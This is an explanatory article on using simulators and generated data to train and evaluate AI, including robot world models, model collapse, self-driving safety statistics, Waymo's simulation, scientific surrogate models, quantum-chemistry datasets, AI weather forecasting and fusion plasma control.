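The drawback is that practice stays close to recorded situations. If no recording shows the towel upside down, no short rollout will reach that state, and a long one would reach it through made-up physics. On their project page, Wang, Chou and colleagues warn that the cloth will "look strange" if a user pushes the simulated arms where the training data never went. Dreamer addresses this by repeatedly returning to the robot to record wherever the current policy goes. Dreamer 4 doesn't collect new recordings this way, so its existing ones have to cover everything the policy will need.

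### What new information a learned simulator can add

Everything a world model generates comes from its training data, the assumptions built into its design, and random numbers, so world models are open to Levine's objection that practice in a simulator teaches a robot nothing new about the world.

A world model has usually been trained on much more data than the policy, and the episodes it generates can pass on some of what it learned. *BWM* (2026) used seven world models to generate training data for the policy π0.5, with 25 episodes from each model for each of two benchmark tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. With data from BWM, the paper's own model, the policy succeeded in 94.5% of 200 attempts, compared with 71.5% for a policy trained on real data. With data from the other six models, success ranged from 14% to 58%. Two tasks are too few to show that generated data is better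 than real data in general, but the results differed enough between models that the choice of world model mattered more than the decision to use one.

Adding more generated data from the same source eventually stops helping. *Active Generative Simulation* (2026) trained policies on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. Raising the number of evenly varied simulated demonstrations from 1,600 to 8,000 left success almost unchanged or lowered it. Success was substantially higher with 800 simulated demonstrations, because a network that rates usefulness for the real task chose them.

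The risk is greater when models train on the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second on the output of the first, and continued for several generations. The text lost its rarer content first and became nonsense by the ninth generation, a decline they called model collapse. But the degradation was minor when they kept 10% of the original data in every generation's training set.

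A model that learns a single number shows why. Suppose the first generation estimates how long a door takes to close from the average of a few real timings, and its estimate is off by $\varepsilon_1$. It then produces the same number of synthetic timings, scattered around that estimate, and the next generation averages those. Its own sampling error $\varepsilon_2$ comes on top. After $n$ generations, the error depends on whether each generation replaced the old data or added to it:

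$$\text{replace: } \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \text{add: } \varepsilon_1 + \frac{\varepsilon_2}{2} + \dots + \frac{\varepsilon_n}{n}$$

If each error has variance $v$, replacing the old data gives a total variance of $nv$ after $n$ generations, which grows without limit. Adding to it gives $v\,(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots)$, which never exceeds $\tfrac{\pi^2}{6}v$, or about $1.64v$. After ten generations, the typical error is 3.2 times that of the first model if the old data was replaced and 1.2 times if it was kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proved the corresponding result for linear regression and found the same pattern in language models and in generators of molecules and images.

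Shumailov's experiment is therefore a poor guide to how developers train world models, since few would throw away their real recordings. Much of the synthetic video in Cosmos 3 also comes from simulators rather than earlier models. NVIDIA used them to produce scenes of colliding objects, robots, traffic and warehouses, which are rare in ordinary video. A physics engine's equations can include physics that a video model hasn't learned, so training on its output can correct the model's mistakes as well as repeat them.

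Keeping the real data prevents collapse but doesn't improve on that data. In the door example, the first error $\varepsilon_1$ stays at full size in every generation, however many synthetic timings follow, and only new measurements of the door can reduce it. This may be why a few real demonstrations added so much to the simulated ones in Ranawaka and colleagues' marker task.

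## Testing robots and self-driving cars in simulation

Developers have to test whether a new policy is better than the old one, however they produced the training data. Robot developers usually test both on real hardware, which can take much longer than training. A humanoid can learn to walk in a 15-minute training run, but a real arm might need a minute for each attempt to put a cup on a shelf, and a person has to reset the scene afterward.

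### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the old policy succeeds in 80% of attempts and the new one in 85%. In 20 trials each, that is 16 successes against 17, and luck can easily reverse the order. The number of trials that each policy needs is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates, and the two $z$ values express how sure the developer wants to be. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which give $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. For 80% and 85%, $n$ comes to about 900.

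| Success rates to tell apart | Trials per policy | Time per policy, at one minute a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 3.3 hours |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 15 hours |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 4 days |
| 80% and 81% | 25,000 | 17 days |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 | 3 days |

With 30 trials per policy, a common number in robotics papers, a researcher can reliably detect only differences in success rate of about 30 percentage points or more. Most changes to a policy improve it by far less, so a team that tests only on real robots often can't tell which changes helped.

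A simulator can run thousands of trials at once. It can also start both policies from exactly the same situation, which a person putting a cup back by hand can't do. If the two policies get the same result in 90% of situations, only the other 10% show which is better, and about 310 paired trials can replace the 900 separate ones.

More trials reduce the effect of chance but not the simulator's errors. An error that makes every policy look 10 points better cancels out when policies are compared. But if the simulated cup has too much friction and only the new policy relies on friction, the simulator may favor the wrong policy, and running 100,000 trials will only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

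### Genesis AI's simulated tests

Genesis AI, a robotics company founded by developers of the simulator in the 2024 speed dispute, uses simulation mainly for testing. According to the company's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), a typical evaluation covers hundreds of tasks with hundreds of episodes each. This would take one operator with one robot more than 200 hours, but it takes less than half an hour in simulation, which is at least 400 times faster. The company doesn't say how many GPUs it used. It spent a year making the simulator trustworthy enough for these evaluations.

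Its engineers look for errors by running the simulator and the real robot side by side from the same starting position. They can feed the policy camera images from one and joint readings from the other, or blend the two. Swapping one input at a time lets them trace a mismatch to the physics, the rendering, the controller or communication delays.

The company then ran three models of different sizes on 14 tasks, both in simulation and on real robots, with 200 episodes per task. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93). A correlation of 1 would mean the real results rise in exact proportion to the simulated ones.

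Some of that agreement may come from the tasks. If a plug is harder to insert than a drawer is to open, both in simulation and in reality, the scores will correlate even if the simulator can't tell two models apart. Genesis AI therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j\right]$$

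Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Genesis AI's result was 0.017, so the simulator's worst ordering mistake for each policy involved an average gap of 1.7 percentage points in real success rate. This is a good result, but the company was measuring its own product on tasks it had chosen. Three models of different sizes are also probably easier to rank than two successive versions of one model.

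In a check from outside the company, Jin and colleagues tested seven versions of a policy both in the RoboTwin simulator and on a real robot. The simulator ranked all seven correctly, and the correlation between the simulated and real averages was above 0.99. The simulated scores were 12 to 15 points too high for every version, so the error almost canceled out when versions were compared. The agreement was much worse for individual tasks, and even the best version hit a block with a hammer far less often in reality than in simulation. A developer could have used this simulator to choose a training recipe, but not to predict whether the robot would hit the block.

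All seven versions had learned in the simulator that tested them, so a higher score could also have meant a closer fit to its quirks. Genesis AI avoids this problem by using only real data to train the models it tests in simulation. The company also finds real data affordable at the scale it currently needs, and says its generated data still needs a lot of work to match real conditions. It plans to use simulators for reinforcement learning later, and will then need another independent test, such as more real trials or a second simulator.

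Genesis AI tested its models without a simulator by measuring how accurately they predicted the actions in a fixed set of recordings, but the scores did not reflect the differences in the models' real performance. Small prediction errors can add up or cancel out over an episode, and a recording can't show which happens.

### Language models steering a simulated humanoid

Researchers can also use simulation to compare models that were not designed for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 25, 2026) tested how well frontier language models could control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The models steered the robot by writing code, while a separate controller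 kept it balanced.

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 scored attempts. With partial credit, it scored 71 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5. All nine models earned full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, they placed only five dishes in the rack. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers.

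Real robots also tend to walk better than they grasp, so the pattern is plausible. But simulators are weakest at contact, and the test can't show whether a bad grasp comes from the model or the simulation. Results also depend on the software between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a Robocurve test on real robot arms in which Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in 10 of 10 with improved ones. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model.

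The choice of tasks can also decide how models rank. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks on which GPT-6 Astra briefly came first. Astra did well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialized robot models showed the opposite pattern, and a few more precision tasks could have put one of them first.

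### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Developers of self-driving cars have tested in simulation for longer and on a larger scale than robot developers, partly because the failures that matter most are rare. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they do better.

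If the true death rate per mile is $F$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-F)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $F$, this chance must fall to 5%, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A single death would extend the test. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human rate, showing that they are safer with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. The same comparison for injuries, which are more frequent, would take 161 million miles. Developers also keep changing the software, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

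Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and need other methods as well, including simulation. A simulator can't simply supply the missing miles, because a simulated mile isn't a sample of real traffic. But a developer can split the problem:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_k f_k\,c_k$$

Here $f_k$ is how often situation $k$ occurs per mile, which developers can measure on the road. The chance that the car crashes in that situation is $c_k$, which they can estimate in a simulator. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 100,000 miles. If the car crashes in 2% of 10,000 simulated versions of that event, it will have one such crash per 5 million miles, provided the simulated versions are realistic. The sum leaves out every situation that nobody has thought of or recorded.

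### Replayed drives and simulated traffic

Other people are harder to simulate than the car. The robotics company Fetch tested its warehouse robots in a simulation where people always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and Fetch found that this "had a huge impact" on its algorithms, according to Understanding Robots.

The simplest way to get realistic traffic is to replay a recorded drive. The new software controls the car that made the recording, and everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording. This works as long as the new software drives much like the old. If it brakes earlier, the car behind still moves as recorded and drives through the test car. The developer then has to decide whether the new software or the replay caused the crash.

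A common remedy is to let simulated drivers follow rules. In the Intelligent Driver Model, which Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000, each driver accelerates at

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

where $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_0$ the speed they would like, $a$ their strongest acceleration and $s$ the gap to the car in front. The gap they want, $s^*$, grows with speed and with how fast they are closing in. When the real gap is smaller than that, they brake. Such drivers react to the car ahead but to little else.

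Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, examined every crash of a driving policy in two benchmarks built from recorded traffic. In Waymax, simulated drivers keep to the recorded paths but adjust their speed by a version of these rules. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attribute 56% to unavoidable behavior by the simulated drivers, some of whom swerved into the car, and 42% to scenarios that started with two road users already touching. They blame the policy for only five. In the other benchmark, nuPlan, pedestrians who don't react caused 4 of the 15 collisions by walking into the car while it was standing still or trying to avoid them. The researchers were judging their own policy, but if they are roughly right, the crash count in such a test mostly reflects flaws in the simulation rather than the policy's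 driving.

### Driving policies that practice against themselves

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained this policy without using recorded drivers or simulated drivers that follow set rules. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one network of six million weights controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. The network receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the lanes and the traffic lights, but no camera images.

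The reward covers reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in the lane and obeying lights and stop signs. The program weights these terms differently for each road user, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network knows the weights only for the road user it is controlling, and has to cope with whatever the others do. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the surrounding traffic improves along with the network, so practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Since most driving is uneventful, training discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments that turned out differently from the critic's predictions.

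Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on a single machine with eight GPUs. The full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or 9,500 years of driving, in less than 10 days. At the stated cost of under $5 per million kilometers, the run cost less than $8,000. The policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks, including Waymax and nuPlan, without training on any human driving.

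In a long simulated test, the driving policy trained by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues averaged 3 million kilometers between incidents, while US drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. This comparison isn't evidence about real roads, because every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, adjusted to put safety first. The researchers also point out that they worked entirely in simulation and left out most of the problem of perceiving the road. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this gap by training on images from a simple driving simulator, though it gives up some speed.

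The method is also hard to reproduce. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two smaller policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. Each trained for 8 to 10 days on one GPU, one covering 630 simulated years of driving and the other 57. On a standard set of routes in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, the policies scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

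The researchers watched 110 red-light violations and found that about 84% came from a difference in rules. CARLA penalizes a car that has crossed the stop line but hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, and their simulator didn't. In the other 16%, the policy had learned to drive around the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the simulated line covered only the lane leading into the intersection. The policies also failed to make progress in CARLA unless training varied how strongly the car responded to steering and acceleration. Since a policy can fail this way when moved between simulators, success in either is weak evidence that it will work on a real street.

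A policy that practices only against copies of itself can also learn driving customs that people don't share. Two copies that meet on a narrow street can settle on any rule about who goes first, as long as both follow it. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) added 30 minutes of human driving to the training as an example for the policies to stay close to. Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The policies coordinated well with recorded human drivers that they hadn't trained on. Recorded drivers can't respond, so this test doesn't show how people would react to the policies.

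### How Waymo uses simulation

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines these methods with a large amount of real driving. By 2021 it was using simulation to prepare for rare events, check new software and replay fatal crashes with its own system as the driver, according to Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021).

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current process, in which one large model is the basis for three systems: the driver, the simulator and a critic that judges driving. Waymo trains a smaller version of each because the large ones are too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. It then trains the driver in the simulator by reinforcement learning. Separately, the critic searches recordings of real driverless trips for poor decisions. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains on them and tests the result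 in the simulator before any release.

Since the driver, the simulator and the critic come from the same model, they may share its errors. If that model predicts cyclists' behavior wrongly, the driver can make a mistake that the simulator doesn't penalize and the critic doesn't flag. A separate system in Waymo's cars checks planned paths, and real trips provide an independent test. Waymo also writes that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations that its cars meet when driving on their own.

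In February, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million miles of real autonomous driving and "billions of miles" in simulation. It also introduced the Waymo World Model, a version of Genie 3 further trained to produce camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Reconstructions from recorded images break down when the simulated car leaves the original route, because no camera recorded the road from there. A generative model fills in the missing view. Engineers can steer the car differently, move other road users or type a request for snow, a tornado or an elephant on the road.

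These scenes show whether the car brakes for an elephant. They are weaker evidence of how an elephant would behave, because Waymo's cars have recorded hardly any elephants and the model relies on what it learned from general video. Waymo illustrates the system with examples but gives no figures for how closely the car's behavior in generated scenes matches its behavior on real roads.

### What the crash record says about simulation

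Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, compared with average human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (about 3, where the human rate predicts 58). The crash counts come from reports Waymo must file with the US road safety regulator, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

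These miles and crashes are real, so the result doesn't depend on a simulator being accurate, but it doesn't show how much simulation contributed. The cars also have lidar and detailed maps, can get advice from remote staff, don't speed, and have no driver who could be drunk. Their software has also learned from a very large amount of real driving, and nobody has run a comparable fleet developed without simulation. The record suggests that Waymo's simulator isn't badly misleading, because Waymo uses it to test changes before release, and a simulator that regularly passed dangerous software would probably have led to more crashes.

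Deaths are still too rare for a separate result. Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need even if it had no deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant comparison. Instead, it cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, because obeying speed limits and red lights removes the cause of many fatal crashes. The second is a better test of skill, but it depends on how accurately the researchers reconstructed the last seconds before each crash.

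## Training scientific AI on the output of simulations

Robot and driving simulators run quickly, and developers worry mainly about whether they are accurate. In much of science, the bigger problem is speed. Chemists, engineers and weather forecasters have simulators they trust for many purposes, but a single run can take hours, and the search for a better battery electrolyte may need millions of runs.

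A surrogate model is a neural network trained to reproduce the output of a slow simulation program, called the solver. Researchers run the solver on a range of cases and use its answers as labels, adjusting the network until its outputs come close to them. The network then handles new cases in a fraction of the time. As in imitation learning, the network has little chance to exploit the solver's bugs, but it still learns the solver's errors.

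### When a surrogate pays for itself

Somebody has to run the solver to make the training data, so a surrogate saves nothing at first. It breaks even after

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{solver}} - c_{\text{surrogate}}}$$

queries, where $C_{\text{data}}$ and $C_{\text{train}}$ are the costs of making the data and training the network, and the lower line is the saving on each query.

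Gonzales, Schotthöfer and Hauck (2026), in *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport*, give all four figures for a simplified hohlraum, the cavity that surrounds the fuel capsule in some fusion experiments. Their surrogate predicts where radiation ends up when an engineer moves the capsule or its shields. The solver takes 35.95 seconds per design. The researchers trained on 592 designs, which took 5.9 hours to compute, and training took another 1.86 hours (6,696 seconds). The surrogate answers in 0.056 seconds, about 640 times faster, so

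$$N^* = \frac{592 \times 35.95 + 6{,}696}{35.95 - 0.056} \approx 780$$

An engineer with 500 designs to check would do better to run the solver. With 10,000 designs, the surrogate would take about 8 hours, including its preparation, and the solver would take 100. The surrogate's figure excludes the 254 solver runs set aside for validation and testing. It is also elapsed time, so it doesn't reflect that training used eight H100s.

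The surrogate's speed hardly affects how many queries it needs to break even. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (2026) approximates this number for fast surrogates as the number of training cases plus the ratio of training time to solver time per case. For the hohlraum that is 592 + 186, or 778 queries, and a surrogate ten times faster would break even at almost the same point. In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recalculated the speedup for the showcase application of a well-known surrogate, the Fourier neural operator. It fell from 440-fold per query to about 1.5-fold once they counted data and training.

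The choice of solver to compare against matters more. Gonzales and colleagues' solver takes only 1.94 seconds on a coarser grid, and compared with that version, the surrogate needs about 15,000 queries to break even. But the coarse solver got the radiation absorbed in the capsule wrong by 10.6%, while the better of their two types of surrogate was off by less than 1%. A solver run as accurate as the surrogate would take an intermediate amount of time, so a fair break-even point probably lies between 780 and 15,000 queries.

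In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) compare each surrogate with the fastest ordinary solver that makes errors of the same size. On three standard test problems, surrogates typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands of queries to break even, and some never did because the matched solver was faster. The full solver takes only 0.04 seconds on one of these problems, so a surrogate can save little time. A few thousand queries were enough on a harder problem, flow past several obstacles, where the error rises sharply even when a coarser grid makes the solver only 10% faster.

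A fine grid alone doesn't make a problem hard in this sense. Huang and colleagues tested surrogates on fluid seeping through porous material, and the number of queries needed to break even rose from about 30,000 on a small grid to 900,000 on a large one. The surrogate had to process more grid points, but the amount of training data limited its accuracy, so a coarse solver could still match it.

Published speedups for AI surrogates often rest on unfair comparisons. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim, who found that 60 of 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver on fluid problems had compared against a weak one. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary solvers still outperform surrogates in some cases, even when the resources spent on data and training are not counted, and that surrogates do best when low or moderate accuracy is enough.

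A search for the best design can exploit a surrogate's errors, as reinforcement learning does in a flawed simulator. Engineers can check the designs it selects with the solver, which takes only a few more runs.

### Quantum chemistry as a source of labels

To predict how a battery liquid behaves, a chemist needs the energy of its atoms in a given arrangement and the force on each atom. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates both from quantum mechanics, using the overall density of the electrons so that it doesn't have to track each one. It approximates how electrons affect one another with a formula called a functional, and chemists choose among many functionals that differ in accuracy and computing time. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system with twice as many electrons takes about eight times as long.

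The surrogate takes the elements, the positions $r_i$ of the atoms, the total charge and the spin, and predicts the energy $E$. Many models then obtain the force on atom $i$ from the way the energy changes as that atom moves:

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

A program can use these forces to move the atoms forward in tiny steps, much as a physics engine moves a cup.

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public collection of molecular labels computed with density functional theory (DFT). Meta and its partners ran more than 140 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 47 each. Meta ran nearly all of them on otherwise idle servers in its own cloud.

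The table shows the average error of UMA-S-1.2, a Meta model, measured against DFT. Chemists usually consider an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole good enough for practical predictions.

| What the model predicts | Error against DFT (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| Energy differences between shapes of one molecule | 0.09 |
| Total energy, biological molecules | 0.71 |
| Total energy, battery liquids and other electrolytes | 1.40 |
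| Total energy, metal complexes | 2.51 |
| Energy to add or remove an electron | 4.08 |
| Energy gap between spin states | 5.69 |

The last two rows are hard because the atoms stay in place and only the electrons change. Larger models cut the error on spin by only about 25%, so the researchers expect the remaining improvement to have to come from better designs. Design has already helped with atoms that are far apart, where the error fell from 4.49 to 0.74 between two versions of the small model.

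Later models keep improving on the same data. *DPA4* (2026) reports that errors on unfamiliar compositions fall from 8.02 to 0.92 kcal/mol as the model grows about fiftyfold. Training the largest version took the equivalent of 8,829 H100-hours, or about $26,000 at $3 an hour. Computing the labels would have cost $66 million even at one cent per core-hour, but Meta gives them away, so other laboratories pay only for training.

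By the rule that break-even exceeds the number of training cases, models trained on OMol25 have to replace more than 140 million DFT calculations. *MACE-POLAR-1* (2026), which presents one such model, calculates the density of a liquid by simulating about 1,000 atoms for a nanosecond. With the usual steps of about a femtosecond, this takes about a million force calculations. But if the computing DFT needs grows with the cube of system size, doing that single run with DFT of the same quality would take more computing than the whole dataset did.

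Several datasets now extend the approach. Open Polymers 2026, which followed in March, covers the polymers that OMol25 lacks. *Democratizing Atomistic Simulation Workflows for the AI Era with the Quantum Accelerator* (2026) also lists collections for molecular crystals and for materials that capture carbon dioxide from air. QCML, cited in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), combines 33.5 million DFT calculations with 14.7 billion less accurate ones that take less compute. Researchers have also begun to use OMol25's other outputs. *A general-purpose electron density model for molecular chemistry* (2026) presents a model that predicts where the electrons are, with a median error of about 1% per electron against DFT.

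### Errors from the solver and unfamiliar cases

All these errors measure distance from DFT, which is itself an approximation. *UniFFBench* (2025) described systematic tests of such models against laboratory measurements as virtually absent.

In *Prediction and Experimental Verification of Electrolyte Solvation Structure*, Kumar, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured the densities of solvents and salt solutions for sodium-ion batteries and compared them with predictions from a UMA model trained on OMol25. The model runs more than 10,000 times faster than DFT. Its predictions followed the measurements closely from one liquid to the next ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is a perfect straight line), but they were 8.5% too high on average. Two models trained on solid inorganic materials had $R^2$ values of only 0.34 and 0.45, and some of their simulations broke down.

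The researchers attribute the 8.5% error partly to the functional behind OMol25, which is known to make molecules attract each other too strongly, and partly to the model's neglect of long-range forces. The functional looks like the more important cause, because MACE-POLAR-1 includes long-range electric forces and its larger version still overestimates the densities of six organic liquids by about 10% on average, compared with 11% for a UMA model. More DFT labels from the same functional wouldn't remove this kind of error, but a few measured densities could remove much of it, because the overestimate is similar from liquid to liquid.

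A surrogate can still be more accurate than the calculations chemists would otherwise run. *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025) cites a benchmark in which five models, four of them trained on OMol25, beat popular density functionals. Meta had the computing power to generate OMol25 with a better functional than most chemists use every day, and models trained on that data benefit from its accuracy.

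Errors can be much larger outside the training data. *Benchmarking foundation potentials against quantum chemistry methods for predicting molecular redox potentials* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of the voltages at which molecules gain electrons, which matter for capturing carbon dioxide. For a group of molecules gaining one electron, UMA's average error against experiment was 0.05 volts, about as good as the best DFT method tested. For four molecules gaining two electrons, UMA's average error was 1.45 volts, compared with 0.14 to 0.22 volts for the DFT methods. OMol25 contains few of the reactive ions that form when molecules gain two electrons.

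UMA was nearly exact on two of the four molecules but off by more than 2 volts on the others, so a chemist without measurements might not know which prediction to trust. Chen and colleagues used the model to find each molecule's shape, then ran one DFT calculation on that shape. This cut the two-electron error to 0.23 volts while avoiding most of the DFT work.

### Weather models trained on blended data

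Weather services have a better way to keep a simulator's errors out of the labels, because they correct the simulation with measurements all the time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physical model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its latest forecast gives a first estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites then adjust that estimate. In the simplest case, a forecast $x_f$ with typical error $\sigma_f$ and a measurement $y$ with typical error $\sigma_y$ combine to

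$$x = \frac{x_f/\sigma_f^2 + y/\sigma_y^2}{1/\sigma_f^2 + 1/\sigma_y^2}$$

If the forecast for a town is 14°C, give or take 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 17°C, give or take 1, the blended estimate is 16.4°C. The full calculation does this for millions of values at once and also uses each reading to correct nearby estimates.

A reanalysis applies the same procedure to decades of old measurements, using one version of the model throughout. The result resembles a digital twin of the atmosphere, except that people don't use it to control the weather.

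According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of AI forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, ECMWF trained its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2018 and then on the blended states that ECMWF produces for its daily forecasts. AIFS is in effect a world model that doesn't take actions as input. It predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and builds a ten-day forecast from 40 such steps.

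AIFS went into regular operation on February 25, 2025, alongside the IFS, ECMWF's physical model. ECMWF reported in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) that it outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. That version produces a single forecast. Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run an AIFS ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

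In that second comparison, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the physics-based IFS ensemble was substantially more accurate than the AIFS ensemble at every forecast length examined, though AIFS runs ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Part of the difference between the two results may arise because training on average error blurs forecasts, which improves the score of a single forecast but hides the range of possible outcomes.

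The study then used past observations to correct both ensembles statistically, and most of the gap disappeared. The remaining gap was mostly significant only for short forecasts. Much of the AI ensemble's disadvantage was therefore systematic error, which can be removed using observations.

Regional weather models are also trained on simulation output. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) describes Bris, which was trained on ERA5 and data from a regional forecasting system. It makes a ten-day forecast in two to three minutes on one GPU and already forecasts temperature more accurately than operational physical models.

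These models still depend on the physical one. AIFS learned from states that the IFS helped to produce, and it needs a new state to start each forecast. Developers are also working on combinations in which an AI forecast steers a physical model's large-scale weather patterns and the physical model computes the rest, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026).

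### Controlling a fusion plasma

For some uses, the break-even count is irrelevant because the answer is needed immediately. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields, and instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so the control system has no time to run a detailed simulation between adjustments. A network can train beforehand in a simulator and then respond quickly on the machine.

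Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists showed in 2022 that a controller trained in simulation could shape the plasma in a real tokamak. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites later work on machines in the United States and China. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers trained in the NSFsim simulator worked in tests on DIII-D, an American tokamak. These controllers use raw signals from the magnetic sensors, which avoids the usual step of first calculating the plasma's shape.

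*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a controller trained in simulation to keep the plasma at the right height. The plasma in this kind of machine is stretched vertically and tends to drift up or down, so magnetic coils must keep pushing it back. The researchers built their simulator from equations for the plasma and coils, combined with data from real runs of the machine. In simulation, the trained controller held the position about as accurately as the standard feedback controller with less effort from the coils. Adding a simple term that corrects lasting errors made it more robust to mismatches between the simulator and the machine, and it then controlled the plasma in the real tokamak.

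The saving in coil effort was found in simulation, and the paper presents the real runs as a demonstration of feasibility. Still, plasma control is more like walking than grasping, because each controller works on one well-understood machine and can correct small errors many times a second.

### Fields without an adequate simulator

Protein structure prediction is the best-known success of AI in science, and its training data came mainly from laboratory measurements. Simulating protein folding takes too much computing for all but small, fast-folding proteins, so simulations could not have supplied hundreds of thousands of structures. Biologists had spent decades measuring structures, mostly with X-rays, and depositing them in the Protein Data Bank, which now holds over 200,000, according to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). DeepMind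 trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the data bank and on the model's own confident predictions for other proteins, so some of the training data was synthetic.

Biologists have no solver for the living cell because they can't write down equations for how its thousands of kinds of molecules interact. They also have no complete archive of data on cells, so a "virtual cell" model has to learn from experiments. *AblateCell* (2026) describes such models as mapping a cell's molecular profile before a change, such as adding a drug or disabling a gene, to its profile afterward. An accurate model would let biologists try treatments on a computer before testing them in the lab.

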